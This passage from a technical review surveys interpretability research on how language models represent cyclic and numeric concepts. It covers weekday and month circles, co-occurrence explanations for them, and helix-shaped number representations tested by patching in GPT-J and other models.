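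The shift that Engels and colleagues had seen did appear within the plane. Early times moved a weekday toward the one before it, and late times moved it toward the one after. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If midnight lay halfway between two days, times close to it would shift the day by more than 20 degrees. Phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" produced shifts of similar size to those from times, so the movement may have little to do with time.

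They then tested whether the model uses position along the circle to represent the time of day. After a prompt like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they computed the expected hour from the model's probabilities for 625 ways of writing a time. Steering the day halfway toward its neighbor along the circle changed the expected hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, and a random push of equal size had as little effect. They also took the average difference between "late" and "early" activations and removed the part that ran along the circle. A push of the same size in this direction moved the expected hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on its sign. So the model represents the time of day at the weekday token, but not on the circle.

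The second possible explanation for the arcs was uncertainty, which would fit the smooth shift of probability that Wurgaft and colleagues produced. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the balance between the two days in five steps, from "always" one day and "never" the other to the reverse, and read the activation at the final period in layer 28.

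When a sentence was undecided between two days, the activations stayed close to the spoke of one of them, meaning the line from the circle's center to that day's point, and moved inward as the sentence became more balanced. At an even split, the average radius was 21 to 27% smaller than for firm statements, while the angle to the nearest spoke barely changed. Once the sentence favored the other day, 76 to 95% of the activations were on that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. If the model had instead averaged the two days, an even choice between Monday and Wednesday on a regular heptagon would have pointed straight at Tuesday, at 62% of the circle's radius.

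The result is clearest for days two or three apart. A continuous circle makes its most obvious prediction about adjacent days, but their spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly.

Wurgaft and colleagues grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Llama 3.1 70B was less certain when the number was larger. In layer 70, each group formed its own circle, and together the circles made a curved cylinder. Steering around any one circle still went through the days in order, so here too uncertainty changed something other than the angle.

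For the last test, Gupta and colleagues checked whether any activations from ordinary text fall on the arcs between the days. They took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the circle and analyzed the rest. At first the activations seemed to fill the space between the days, because their typical scatter around their own day was 0.65 times the circle's radius and neighboring days are only 0.90 radii apart.

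The scatter could mean that context moves a day around the circle, or that it pushes all seven days in the same direction. To distinguish the two, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes a common push but not a rotation, because a rotation moves opposite days in opposite directions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the points formed seven clear clusters, so the words before a day mostly shift the whole ring without rotating it.

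### What does low sensitivity mean?

The sensitivity argument depends on an earlier finding about language models in general. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes regions where small changes to an activation barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where small changes affect it much more. The regions become more distinct with training and in larger models. If real inputs always fall inside such regions, they probably never reach the sensitive positions on the circle.

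*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) complicates that inference. It compared activations from real text with artificial ones drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance, in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Sensitivity at a single point did not distinguish the two kinds. But the path between two real activations usually crossed a ridge of high sensitivity that was missing between two artificial ones. Ridge height separated real from artificial pairs with scores of 0.94 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

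The pairs in that test were random tokens from unrelated documents. A ridge between Monday and Tuesday therefore shows that they are distinct activations, as almost any two are, and isn't specific to weekdays. It would be evidence against continuity only if there were no ridge between values of a quantity that really is continuous, which Finlayson and colleagues didn't test. They expect a more complex picture for very similar activations, which may lie on the same smooth curve or surface.

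It is also unclear why the stable regions exist. One possible explanation is error correction. A model that packs more features into its activations than they have dimensions has to remove the resulting noise, so it should be insensitive to small changes that don't line up with a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They pushed activations toward one concept, such as gender or wealth, or toward a mixture of two, and measured how far they had to go before the output changed markedly. Mixtures needed a slightly larger push, about 5% larger for an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions under their typical fit. This supports the error-correction explanation, but the effect is small and none of the concepts was cyclic. Gupta and colleagues, including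 Heimersheim, acknowledge that it is not yet known whether low sensitivity reliably marks the places where real activations lie.

The seven minima may simply reflect the seven day names in the output vocabulary. Moving around the circle changes the scores of those tokens a great deal, even in sentences where no day is likely to come next. Gupta and colleagues therefore excluded all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output. The signal became much weaker, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 other tokens showed the peaks too, and the tokens with the most regular sevenfold pattern weren't names of days. The day names therefore account for part of the signal's strength but not for its seven peaks.

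They also used the same interpolation as Wurgaft and colleagues, so the model might be less sensitive along a path that curves differently between the days. This is possible because Modell and colleagues found that the ring in Mistral 7B weaves up and down outside its plane. But if the model's real curve lies somewhere else, that would not be a good defense of the fitted curve.

On balance, the evidence favors seven separate states in Llama 3.1 8B, mainly because of the tests with clock times, uncertainty and web text. The only evidence for Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL is the sensitivity map, which is weak in GPT-2 XL. This conclusion should not be extended to other curves, because weekdays are a discrete concept. English has no word for a day between Monday and Tuesday, so a model trained on text has little use for a state between them. The seven states can still form a real circle, with similar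 days close together. Whether models use that circle for calendar arithmetic is a separate question, and they may.

### How to test months and hours

Dates can help test whether the month circle is continuous, because they mark positions within a month. In "on 28 March" the number comes before the month, so the activation at "March" can reflect it. If the circle is continuous and the months are 30 degrees apart, this activation should shift up to 15 degrees toward April for late dates and up to 15 degrees toward February for early ones. To count as evidence, the shift would have to be clearly larger than the one that a word such as "rainy" or "dusty" produces. Steering along the arc in an early layer would also have to change what the model writes about the date, such as how many days are left in the month. The test is worth trying because "winter" sits between December and January on Mistral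 7B's month circle.

Hours allow a stricter test, because text can also name the times between them. Researchers could fit a curve through the activations for whole hours only, then check whether the activation for "3:30" falls on the arc between 3 and 4. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar check for series of numbers with a given mean and spread. Combining a curve for the mean with a curve for the spread gave points that didn't match the average activations of real series. *MAxBench* (2026) instead picks random points on a curve between two averages, inserts each into the model and examines the output text. That can show whether the output stays on topic, but a test on hours would also need to check that the output gives the right time.

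The sensitivity test would reveal more about hours than about days, because researchers can compare times that are closer and closer together, such as 3:00 with 3:30, 3:15 and 3:05. If the ridge between two times shrinks to nothing as they get closer, the model has a continuous scale, but if the ridge stays about the same height between any two times, the hours are separate states like the days. In Llama 3.1 8B, researchers could start with the direction off the weekday circle that already moves the predicted hour.

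## Why do weekdays and months form a circle?

Even if a model has only seven separate states for the days, their calendar order needs an explanation, since the model is trained only on text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the order to how often words appear near each other. For example, January occurs near February more often than near August. A system that compresses many such regularities into a limited number of dimensions ends up with a ring. The paper covers months, historical years and places, but the argument also applies to weekdays.

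### Counting which months appear together

The theory starts with word embeddings, an older and simpler technology than language models. A method such as word2vec gives each word one fixed vector and trains the vectors so that words that often appear near each other become similar. All it can learn from is how often each pair of words co-occurs. Karkada and other colleagues had shown in 2025 that the result is close to a direct calculation, which begins with a score for each pair of words i and j:

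M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ · (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

P(i, j) is how often the two words appear near each other, and P(i)P(j) is how often this would happen by chance. A pair that co-occurs at the chance rate scores 0, and one that co-occurs twice as often scores 0.67. The scores for all pairs form a table, or matrix.

The next step is to find the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix only rescales when it multiplies the list. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. Each dimension of the embeddings is one eigenvector times the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value, starting with the largest.

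For months, the theory assumes that the score depends only on the interval between them. January and March then score the same as October and December. In Wikipedia, the score falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. Karkada and colleagues give the whole year a length of 2, so one month is 1/6, and write

C(x) = Σ exp(−|x + 2n| / σ)

where x is the interval, σ sets how slowly the association fades, and the sum runs over all whole numbers n. The sum is there because a text that mentions January and April may mean this April, last April or the next one. With σ = 1, which is half a year and serves here only as an example, the values are:

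| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.31 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

January's row of the matrix starts at 1.31, falls to 0.85 at July and climbs back to 1.16 at December. Each later month's row is the previous month's row shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front, so the matrix is circulant.

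### Why the matrix produces a circle

Suppose each month has a value from a cosine wave that completes one cycle per year. January has cos 0° = 1, February cos 30° = 0.87, April cos 90° = 0 and July cos 180° = −1. Multiplying this list by the matrix gives each month a new value, the sum of all twelve old values, each weighted by C for the interval between the two months.

Every interval from one to five months occurs twice, once before the month and once after it, with the same weight. If the month sits at angle θ and the interval is α degrees, the two values add up to

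cos(θ − α) + cos(θ + α) = 2 · cos α · cos θ

The factor 2 · cos α is the same for every month, so each pair contributes a fixed multiple of the month's old value, cos θ, as do the month itself and the one opposite. The new list of values is therefore the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. With the values in the table, that constant is 1.13.

The sine wave works in the same way and has the same factor. Because the factors are equal, both directions are stretched equally, so plotting each month's cosine value against its sine value gives exactly the circular code with period 12.

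Waves with two or more cycles per year are also eigenvectors, but with smaller factors, 0.33 for two cycles and 0.17 for three. The flat list, in which all months have the same value, has the largest factor, but subtracting the average before computing principal components removes it. The one-cycle pair then has the largest remaining factor.

The full embedding of a month at position x is then, up to a constant,

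(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

with the amplitudes

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), where k_n = πn

For σ = 1, the first amplitude is √(2/10.87) = 0.43 and the second is √(2/40.48) = 0.22. This formula is exact only for infinitely many points around the year, and the version for twelve points gives 0.43 and 0.23.

The ring that turns once a year has about twice the radius of the ring that turns twice a year. In the example, the first ring accounts for 61% of the variance between months and the second for 17%. The formula also implies that the first ring's radius is never more than twice the second's, however slowly the association fades. A two-dimensional plot of the first ring therefore shows a clean circle but, in the example, leaves out 39% of the variance.

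A third dimension adds the two-cycle wave, which might be high in January and July and low in April and October. This bends the ring into a saddle, which Karkada and colleagues compare to a Pringles chip. Modell and colleagues had seen the month ring in Mistral 7B weave up and down in this way and suggested that the bending might help later layers. If the wave causes the bending, it would be there whether or not it helps.

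### Do real text and real models fit?

Karkada and colleagues measured how often the 25,000 most frequent words co-occur in 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The part of the co-occurrence matrix for months was close to circulant. The exponential curve fitted well at every interval except zero, where a month is paired with itself. This mismatch has little effect, because adding the same number to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally and leaves their order unchanged.

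The month embeddings formed the predicted loop, as did the 365 dates of the year when the researchers treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words. But some of this agreement follows from the method, since they computed the embeddings from the eigenvectors of the matrix instead of training them. The match mainly shows that real text is regular enough for the idealized matrix to be a good approximation. The theory also predicted the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute size.

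Language models are a harder test, because they learn from much more than pair counts. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts of the form "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activation at the month. The activations formed a loop that closely resembled the predicted one. A plausible reason, which they take from earlier work, is that language models learn simple pairwise statistics first and build more complex ones on top.

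"May" is also a common verb, so its word embedding sits out of place in the circle of months, and Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they computed the principal components. When they gave Gemma the word alone, "May" stayed out of place through all the layers. When it followed "The month of the year is", it moved into the circle as the activations passed through the network. The theory assigns each word one fixed vector, so it can't explain this effect of context.

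### Removing every pair of months

If the order came only from passages that mention two months together, deleting that information should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and left the rest of the matrix unchanged. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the matrix rather than the text. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings.

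The months still formed a circle in the right order, again without "May". The similarities between their embeddings were close to the scores that the researchers had deleted.

Their explanation is that the months are only a few of the many words that depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way around. Suppose each word i has a season t_i in which it is most common. The probability of seeing it at time t is then

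P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If the time of year is the only thing that connects two words, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

where K depends only on the gap between the two seasons. The regularity that the first derivation had to assume now follows from a hidden variable, the time of year, which no single word states.

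This also explains why the circle survives when the month pairs are deleted. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes 144 entries regardless of vocabulary size. With enough seasonal words, the deletion barely changes the leading eigenvectors.

To test this, the researchers built a small matrix from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the month pairs still at zero. This was enough to recover the order of the months. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months came out scrambled. The researchers had picked the seasonal words by how strongly their embeddings aligned with those of the months, which favored a good result. Adding more words drawn at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, but more slowly.

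Karkada and colleagues ran the deletion test only on word embeddings of months. Nobody has trained a language model on text without such pairs, which would be far more expensive.

### The circle as a way to save space

A model could instead give each month its own direction at right angles to all the others, which would make the months easier to tell apart. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied when a network forms a ring in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They turned WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in each block of 20 lines. They then trained a small autoencoder to compress each list, for example into 1,000 numbers, and reconstruct it.

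When a network has fewer dimensions than words to represent, the words' directions have to overlap, so one word's presence affects the reconstruction of another. Prieto and colleagues found that this interference can be useful when words tend to occur together, whereas earlier theory treated it as noise that the network should suppress. In their autoencoder, "December" raises the reconstructed value of "Christmas", which is usually right. If a block of text mentions all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, because the months' directions are spread around a ring.

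The ring appeared in both the principal components of the raw word lists and the autoencoder's learned weights. A second network, which used a two-layer transformer (the architecture of language models) for a related task on WikiText, also arranged the months in a ring. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the autoencoder arranged the seven weekdays in a ring. This is the most direct evidence that word statistics alone can produce the weekday circle.

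The ring depends on the autoencoder having few dimensions. In a toy version with twelve artificial months, the autoencoder formed a ring when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it placed the months in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each month its own direction. On real text, the month ring also disappeared as the autoencoder grew, while the Roman numerals from I to X kept their order up to larger sizes. This suggests that larger language models might not have the same rings as smaller ones, although larger models also have to store far more than 10,000 words.

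### Can a prompt reorder the days?

If co-occurrence in the training text creates the circular order, co-occurrence within a prompt might change it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They arranged the seven weekdays in a shuffled order around a ring and filled the prompt with randomly chosen pairs of days that were neighbors on it.

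At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the real calendar at first, but stopped after a few examples and gradually switched to the new order as the prompt grew longer. The ordinary week was therefore still the most prominent pattern in the activations after the model's predictions had stopped following it.

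When unrelated words replaced the weekdays, the new layout dominated the first two components. To test whether the model used this layout, Park and colleagues changed only those two components to move a word's activation to another word's place on the ring. The model's top prediction was then a neighbor of the new place in 61% of cases, compared with 20% with no change. Changing three components raised this to 77%. The researchers call the causal link strong but incomplete, and they did not run this test on the weekdays.

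*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, based on the same model and a 4-by-4 grid of unrelated words. Some attention heads copy information from the previous token into the current one. Others look up what followed the current token earlier in the prompt. Together, these heads can solve the task by recall, without a map of the grid.

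Switching off the 32 strongest heads of the first kind destroyed the grid pattern and cut accuracy from about 90% to 30%. Switching off the 32 strongest of the second kind cut accuracy to about 40% but left the pattern intact. In a toy calculation, taking 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbors on the grid was enough to make the grid appear in a plot. On this view, the pattern is a byproduct of copying. The experiments did not include weekdays, but the second day of each pair in Park and colleagues' prompts always follows one of its new neighbors, so copying could produce the shuffled ring too.

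Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use such a layout for anything else. OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Gemma 3 formed the layouts, which were grids and lines of unrelated words. The models then saw examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down", and had to apply it to a new word. Accuracy reached about 40% on the smallest grid and was poor elsewhere. It rose substantially, in some cases above 75%, when the prompt gave each word's coordinates. The models could therefore often work out the rule but made little use of the layout in their own activations.

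### Sequences that don't wrap around

Historical years also co-occur more often the closer they are, but 1700 and 2020 are not neighbors the way January and December are. The matrix still has equal values along each diagonal, but its rows don't wrap around. Karkada and colleagues prove that its eigenvectors are still waves, though they no longer complete a whole number of cycles or come in pairs with equal eigenvalues.

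With σ = 1, the first wave completes about 0.65 of a cycle between the first year and the last, and the second completes about 1.05. Plotting one against the other gives an open horseshoe. The faster waves add ripples along it, and a linear probe can combine many of these waves to recover the year.

Wikipedia embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years stand out from their neighbors. Because the theory's rule depends only on the interval between years, it also predicts that the two ends of the range are mirror images of each other. In GPT-2 small, however, Modell and colleagues found the 1990s much more spread out than the 1900s, which such a rule can't produce.

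Rippled curves also occur where word statistics can't be the direct cause. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, chooses where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, although it receives text as tokens rather than individual characters.

The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance between these averages, and the counts formed a single twisting curve in the space of those components. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 even though the counts did not lie on a straight line.

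Gurnee and colleagues attribute the ripples to the need to save space while keeping neighboring counts distinct. On a straight line, 150 counts would be either too close together or spread over an enormous range, and giving each count its own direction would use too many dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions avoids both problems. The mathematics is much the same as Karkada and colleagues'. Gurnee and colleagues start from a circulant matrix in which each point resembles only its neighbors, and keep only the leading eigenvectors, which removes the fast waves. On the resulting curve, a count resembles its neighbors, is opposed to counts further away, and mildly resembles some that are further still.

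The similarity has a different source here. The number of characters so far is not a word in the text, so it has no co-occurrence statistics and the model has to compute it. Attention heads in the first two layers do this by adding up the lengths of the tokens. Claude uses this count to decide whether to break the line, since its prediction changed when the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count. A later attention head rotates the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which lets it detect that the line is nearly full.

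### Circles that come from calculation

Two networks can therefore have similar shapes for different reasons, and Prieto and colleagues propose names for the two kinds of feature involved. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "March", is present. These features form a ring only if the words tend to occur together in a cyclic pattern and the network is short of space. A value-coding feature records a quantity that the network uses, such as the sine of an angle, and a ring appears because the network computes with sines and cosines.

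To show the second kind, they trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the data, so no two numbers occurred together more often than any other two. The network still learned a circle. Its accuracy was 94% when they kept only the sine and cosine directions of its embeddings, and 3% when they removed only those directions.

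Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches what occurs together in the data. For months in a language model, this check doesn't settle why the ring forms. Neighboring months do occur together, but the training text also contains questions such as which month comes five months after November, and a ring would help a model answer them. A model could get its ring from word statistics and later learn to calculate with it, or never use it.

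The co-occurrence account explains why the representations form a circle, but not whether models use it. It does remove one argument that they do, which is that a circle so well suited to calendar arithmetic must have formed for that purpose. GPT-2 has clear circles of weekdays and months but gets almost all calendar sums wrong, as one would expect if the circle forms before the model can use it for arithmetic.

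## Which periods do models' number representations contain?

Whole numbers do not form a cycle as months do, but in decimal notation their last digit repeats every ten numbers and their last two digits every hundred. The periods that researchers have found in models' number representations mostly follow this notation. The shortest, 2, 5 and 10, are the best established.

### Where the spikes come from

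Zhou and colleagues found short-period spikes in GPT-2-XL's number embeddings after fine-tuning the model on addition, but the fine-tuning probably didn't create them. Several other pretrained models have similar spikes in their embeddings. When the researchers trained the same architecture from random weights on addition alone, its embeddings had no short-period spikes. That model got 94.4% of held-out sums right, compared with 99.7% for the pretrained one.

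They also tested whether pretrained embeddings help a network learn addition. GPT-2 small, trained on addition from a random start, reached 54% accuracy. When they gave it the pretrained embeddings, froze them and started everything else at random, it reached 100% in each of five runs. This doesn't show that the spikes caused the improvement, because pretrained embeddings also contain other information. In a two-dimensional map of GPT-2's embeddings, for instance, the numbers grouped by size as well as by whether they were multiples of 10.

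### Why the periods divide powers of ten

The remainder when a number is divided by T depends only on the number's last digit if T divides 10, and only on its last two digits if T divides 100. For example, 47, 147 and 347 all leave remainder 7 when divided by 20, because 100 is a multiple of 20. But they leave remainders 5, 0 and 4 when divided by 7.

Numbers with the same ending are often used in similar ways in text. Prices often end in 99, and estimates in 0 or 5. A model can store such regularities as patterns with periods like 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, because a number's last one or two digits determine its position in each of these cycles, though not in a cycle of 7. Fu and colleagues found the same spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a count of how often each number occurs in training text.

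They also trained small transformers on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16, then tried to read remainders from the embeddings with linear probes. The probes perfectly recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from the base-10 model, and by 3, 5 and 15 from the base-15 model. On the base-16 model, the probes performed at chance, and that model's spectrum had peaks at arbitrary places.

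Fu and colleagues explain the difference by factorization. Ten is 2 × 5 and fifteen is 3 × 5, so a model can split the last digit into two smaller, independent problems. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so it doesn't split this way. The base-16 result shows that a repeating notation isn't enough, since the last digit in base 16 also repeats every 16 numbers. The factorization account is less secure because it rests on only one base that doesn't split.

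Pretrained models' number representations are less strictly decimal than their spectra suggest. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the embeddings of single-token numbers below 1,000 to predict each number's remainder after division by a given divisor. In the table, each column is a divisor, and a score of 0 means chance and 100 means perfect.

| Model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
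| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | −10.4 | 77.6 | 98.4 | −12.8 | 32.0 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 95.7 | 99.7 | −7.1 | 29.9 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 82.0 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 54.5 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 95.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

A probe can read remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from every model tested. It can partly read remainders for 4 and 8, which divide 100 and 1,000, from the smaller models. The divisors 3, 7 and 9 divide no power of ten, and a probe can't read their remainders from GPT-2 XL's embeddings. But it can read remainders for 3 from Llama 3 8B, and for all three from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Mamba-2.8B, a much smaller model, scores 99.4 for 3. The spikes therefore show which periods are strongest in a model, but weaker ones can also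 be present.

### One line and four rings

A ring with period 10 can't distinguish 7 from 97, so Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a representation of size as well as periodic patterns in GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer. The numbers 0 to 360 again gave spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component was roughly a straight line up to 99 but broke at 100, and they inferred that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space. They therefore limited their analysis to sums of two numbers below 100, so their results on how GPT-J uses these representations apply only to that range.

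They combined the line and the rings in one formula, the generalized helix. The activation for a number a is

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T_k), sin(2πa/T_k)]

B(a) is a list of 2k + 1 values: the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of k periods. C is a matrix whose columns assign each value a direction in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional activation space. With one period, the formula describes a helix, on which the point circles a ring and moves along a line as a grows. With several periods, each period has its own ring, and all the rings share the same line. Kantamneni and Tegmark used the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

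Three examples show what each part contributes:

| a | Ring with T = 2 | Ring with T = 5 | Ring with T = 10 | Ring with T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | (−1, 0) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.13, 0.99) |
| 28 | (1, 0) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.19, 0.98) |
| 37 | (−1, 0) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.68, 0.73) |

The numbers 27 and 37 have the same positions on the three short rings and differ only on the line and on the long ring (T = 100). The numbers 27 and 28 are very close together on the long ring but far apart on the short ones.

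To fit the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark took the activations at the first number in prompts of the form "a+b=". In each layer they reduced these to 100 principal components, used linear regression to find the coefficients that best turned B(a) into those components, and converted the result back to the full space. The activation at a can't depend on b, which comes later in the prompt, so there are only 100 different activations to fit, one per value of a, and 100 components lose practically nothing. With all four periods, the regression has nine coefficients per component for 100 data points, so it can't fit every possible arrangement of the numbers.

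In the fitted helix, rings with longer periods were generally larger. Most of the directions were close to perpendicular, but the line and the sine for T = 100 pointed in similar directions.

The linear term a in the helix formula is an approximation. In GPT-J, the distance between the activations of a and a + δ grows in proportion to δ among the single digits, but more slowly over the full range up to 99. According to *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), models represent size on a scale that is logarithmic overall but nearly linear over short stretches. This would reconcile earlier findings of a logarithmic scale with findings that linear probes worked best on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 40 to 80, which the linear term can't express.

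### Does GPT-J use the helix?

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching. They ran GPT-J on a prompt a′ + b, replaced the activation at a′ with the fitted point for a, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to a + b rose. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts that GPT-J could answer.

They compared the helix with several other replacements. Patching in the actual activation for a shows the effect when no information is left out. The first nine principal components have as many dimensions as the helix but assume no shape. "Rings only" is the helix without its linear component, and the polynomial uses the powers of a from 1 to 9. They also tested whether the helix matters beyond addition, using five tasks that each have a single variable number. The table gives the largest rise in any layer.

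| Task | Helix | Principal components | Rings only | Actual activation | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, a + b | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 8.34 | 3.09 |
| Subtraction, a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 7.45 | 2.93 |
| Division of a by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 5.48 | 4.55 |
| Multiplication, a × 1.5 (even a) | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 7.86 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
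| Equation, solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 6.70 | 2.98 |

On addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the actual activation, compared with 73% for the principal components and 37% for the polynomial. The principal components capture as much variance as any nine dimensions can, so the helix must have beaten them by being closer to the part of the activation that GPT-J uses for addition. Removing the helix's directions from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

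The rings did nearly as well without the line. But the ring with T = 100 already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own place, so this result doesn't show that GPT-J can add numbers without representing their size.

The helix performed worse than the principal components on three tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and the equation. The equation is the most revealing, because solving x − a = 0 only requires repeating a, yet the helix achieved just 68% of the full effect. GPT-J's activation at a number therefore seems to contain something beyond the line and the four rings that helps it name the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses the helix for addition, and that other tasks may need additional structure.

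A formula with nine terms might fit almost anything, so the researchers ran several controls. Shuffling the numbers before fitting produced a helix with no causal effect. A helix fitted on 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components when patching with the other 20%. The results also held for the second number, b.

One continuity test fitted a helix with only the period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13 and so on up to 93 into the same space. Each landed roughly where it belonged, with 93 between 89 and 95. The test covered only whole numbers, so it doesn't show what a point halfway between 27 and 28 would represent in the model.

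Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching on addition with Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In both models, the helix and the rings beat the other fits for most numbers of periods. This agreement concerns how the models represent the numbers being added. The evidence on how they combine those numbers is weaker for Llama.

### How firm is the period of 100?

The choice of 100 was partly an assumption about base 10, since the spectrum alone isn't enough to determine it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found many long-period components in GPT-J, and the ordering of numbers by size may account for some of them. The break at 100 would also produce long-period components. A pattern that depends on the tens digit would add components with periods of 100, 50, 33.3, 25, 20 and so on.

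The range of numbers also limits which periods the transform can use. Over 360 numbers, a wave with period 100 would complete 3.6 cycles. The transform uses only whole numbers of cycles, so the nearest available periods are 90 and 120.

The patching results give better support. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested every combination of one to four periods from the candidates 2, 5, 10 and 100, and for each number of periods kept the combination with the largest average effect. In Pythia-6.9B, the best single period was 100, the best pair was 10 and 100, and the best three were 5, 10 and 100. So a period of roughly 100 clearly matters, but showing that the model uses 100 specifically would require comparing it with periods such as 80 or 150.

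For numbers from 0 to 99, the ring with T = 100 is also hard to separate from the line, because a sine wave with period 100 completes exactly one cycle over this range and has a correlation of −0.78 with a. A fit can therefore attribute part of the effect of size to either the ring or the line, which may be why the directions fitted for the two in GPT-J were similar.

Feucht and colleagues checked every whole-number period from 1 to 150. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sums of two numbers from 1 to 199 and fitted a circular probe for each period to the activation at the final token, where the model assembles the answer. From about layer 15, the probes worked clearly at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. At longer periods they still worked well, but the signal spread over many neighboring periods, as expected, because waves with periods of 100 and 105 are almost the same over so short a range. They kept 50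 and 100, partly because Kantamneni and Tegmark had used 100 and partly because these periods fit a base-10 system. The two studies therefore share an assumption about long periods and don't independently confirm a period of 100.

### One number more or less

The range of numbers analyzed affects short periods too. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a prominent spike at period 2 when they analyzed 360 numbers, but it disappeared with 361. They call this sensitivity a limitation, and arithmetic explains most of it. A wave that alternates between even and odd numbers completes exactly 180 cycles over 360 numbers, but 180.5 over 361. Because 180.5 isn't a whole number, the Fourier transform spreads the wave over several frequencies, and the closest one has only 64% of the original height. Period 10 is barely affected because 36.1 cycles is close to 36, so the closest frequency still has 98% of the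 original height.

Period 2 remains when a researcher adds one number. It had a causal effect in the patching test, and neurons in later layers of GPT-J respond to it.

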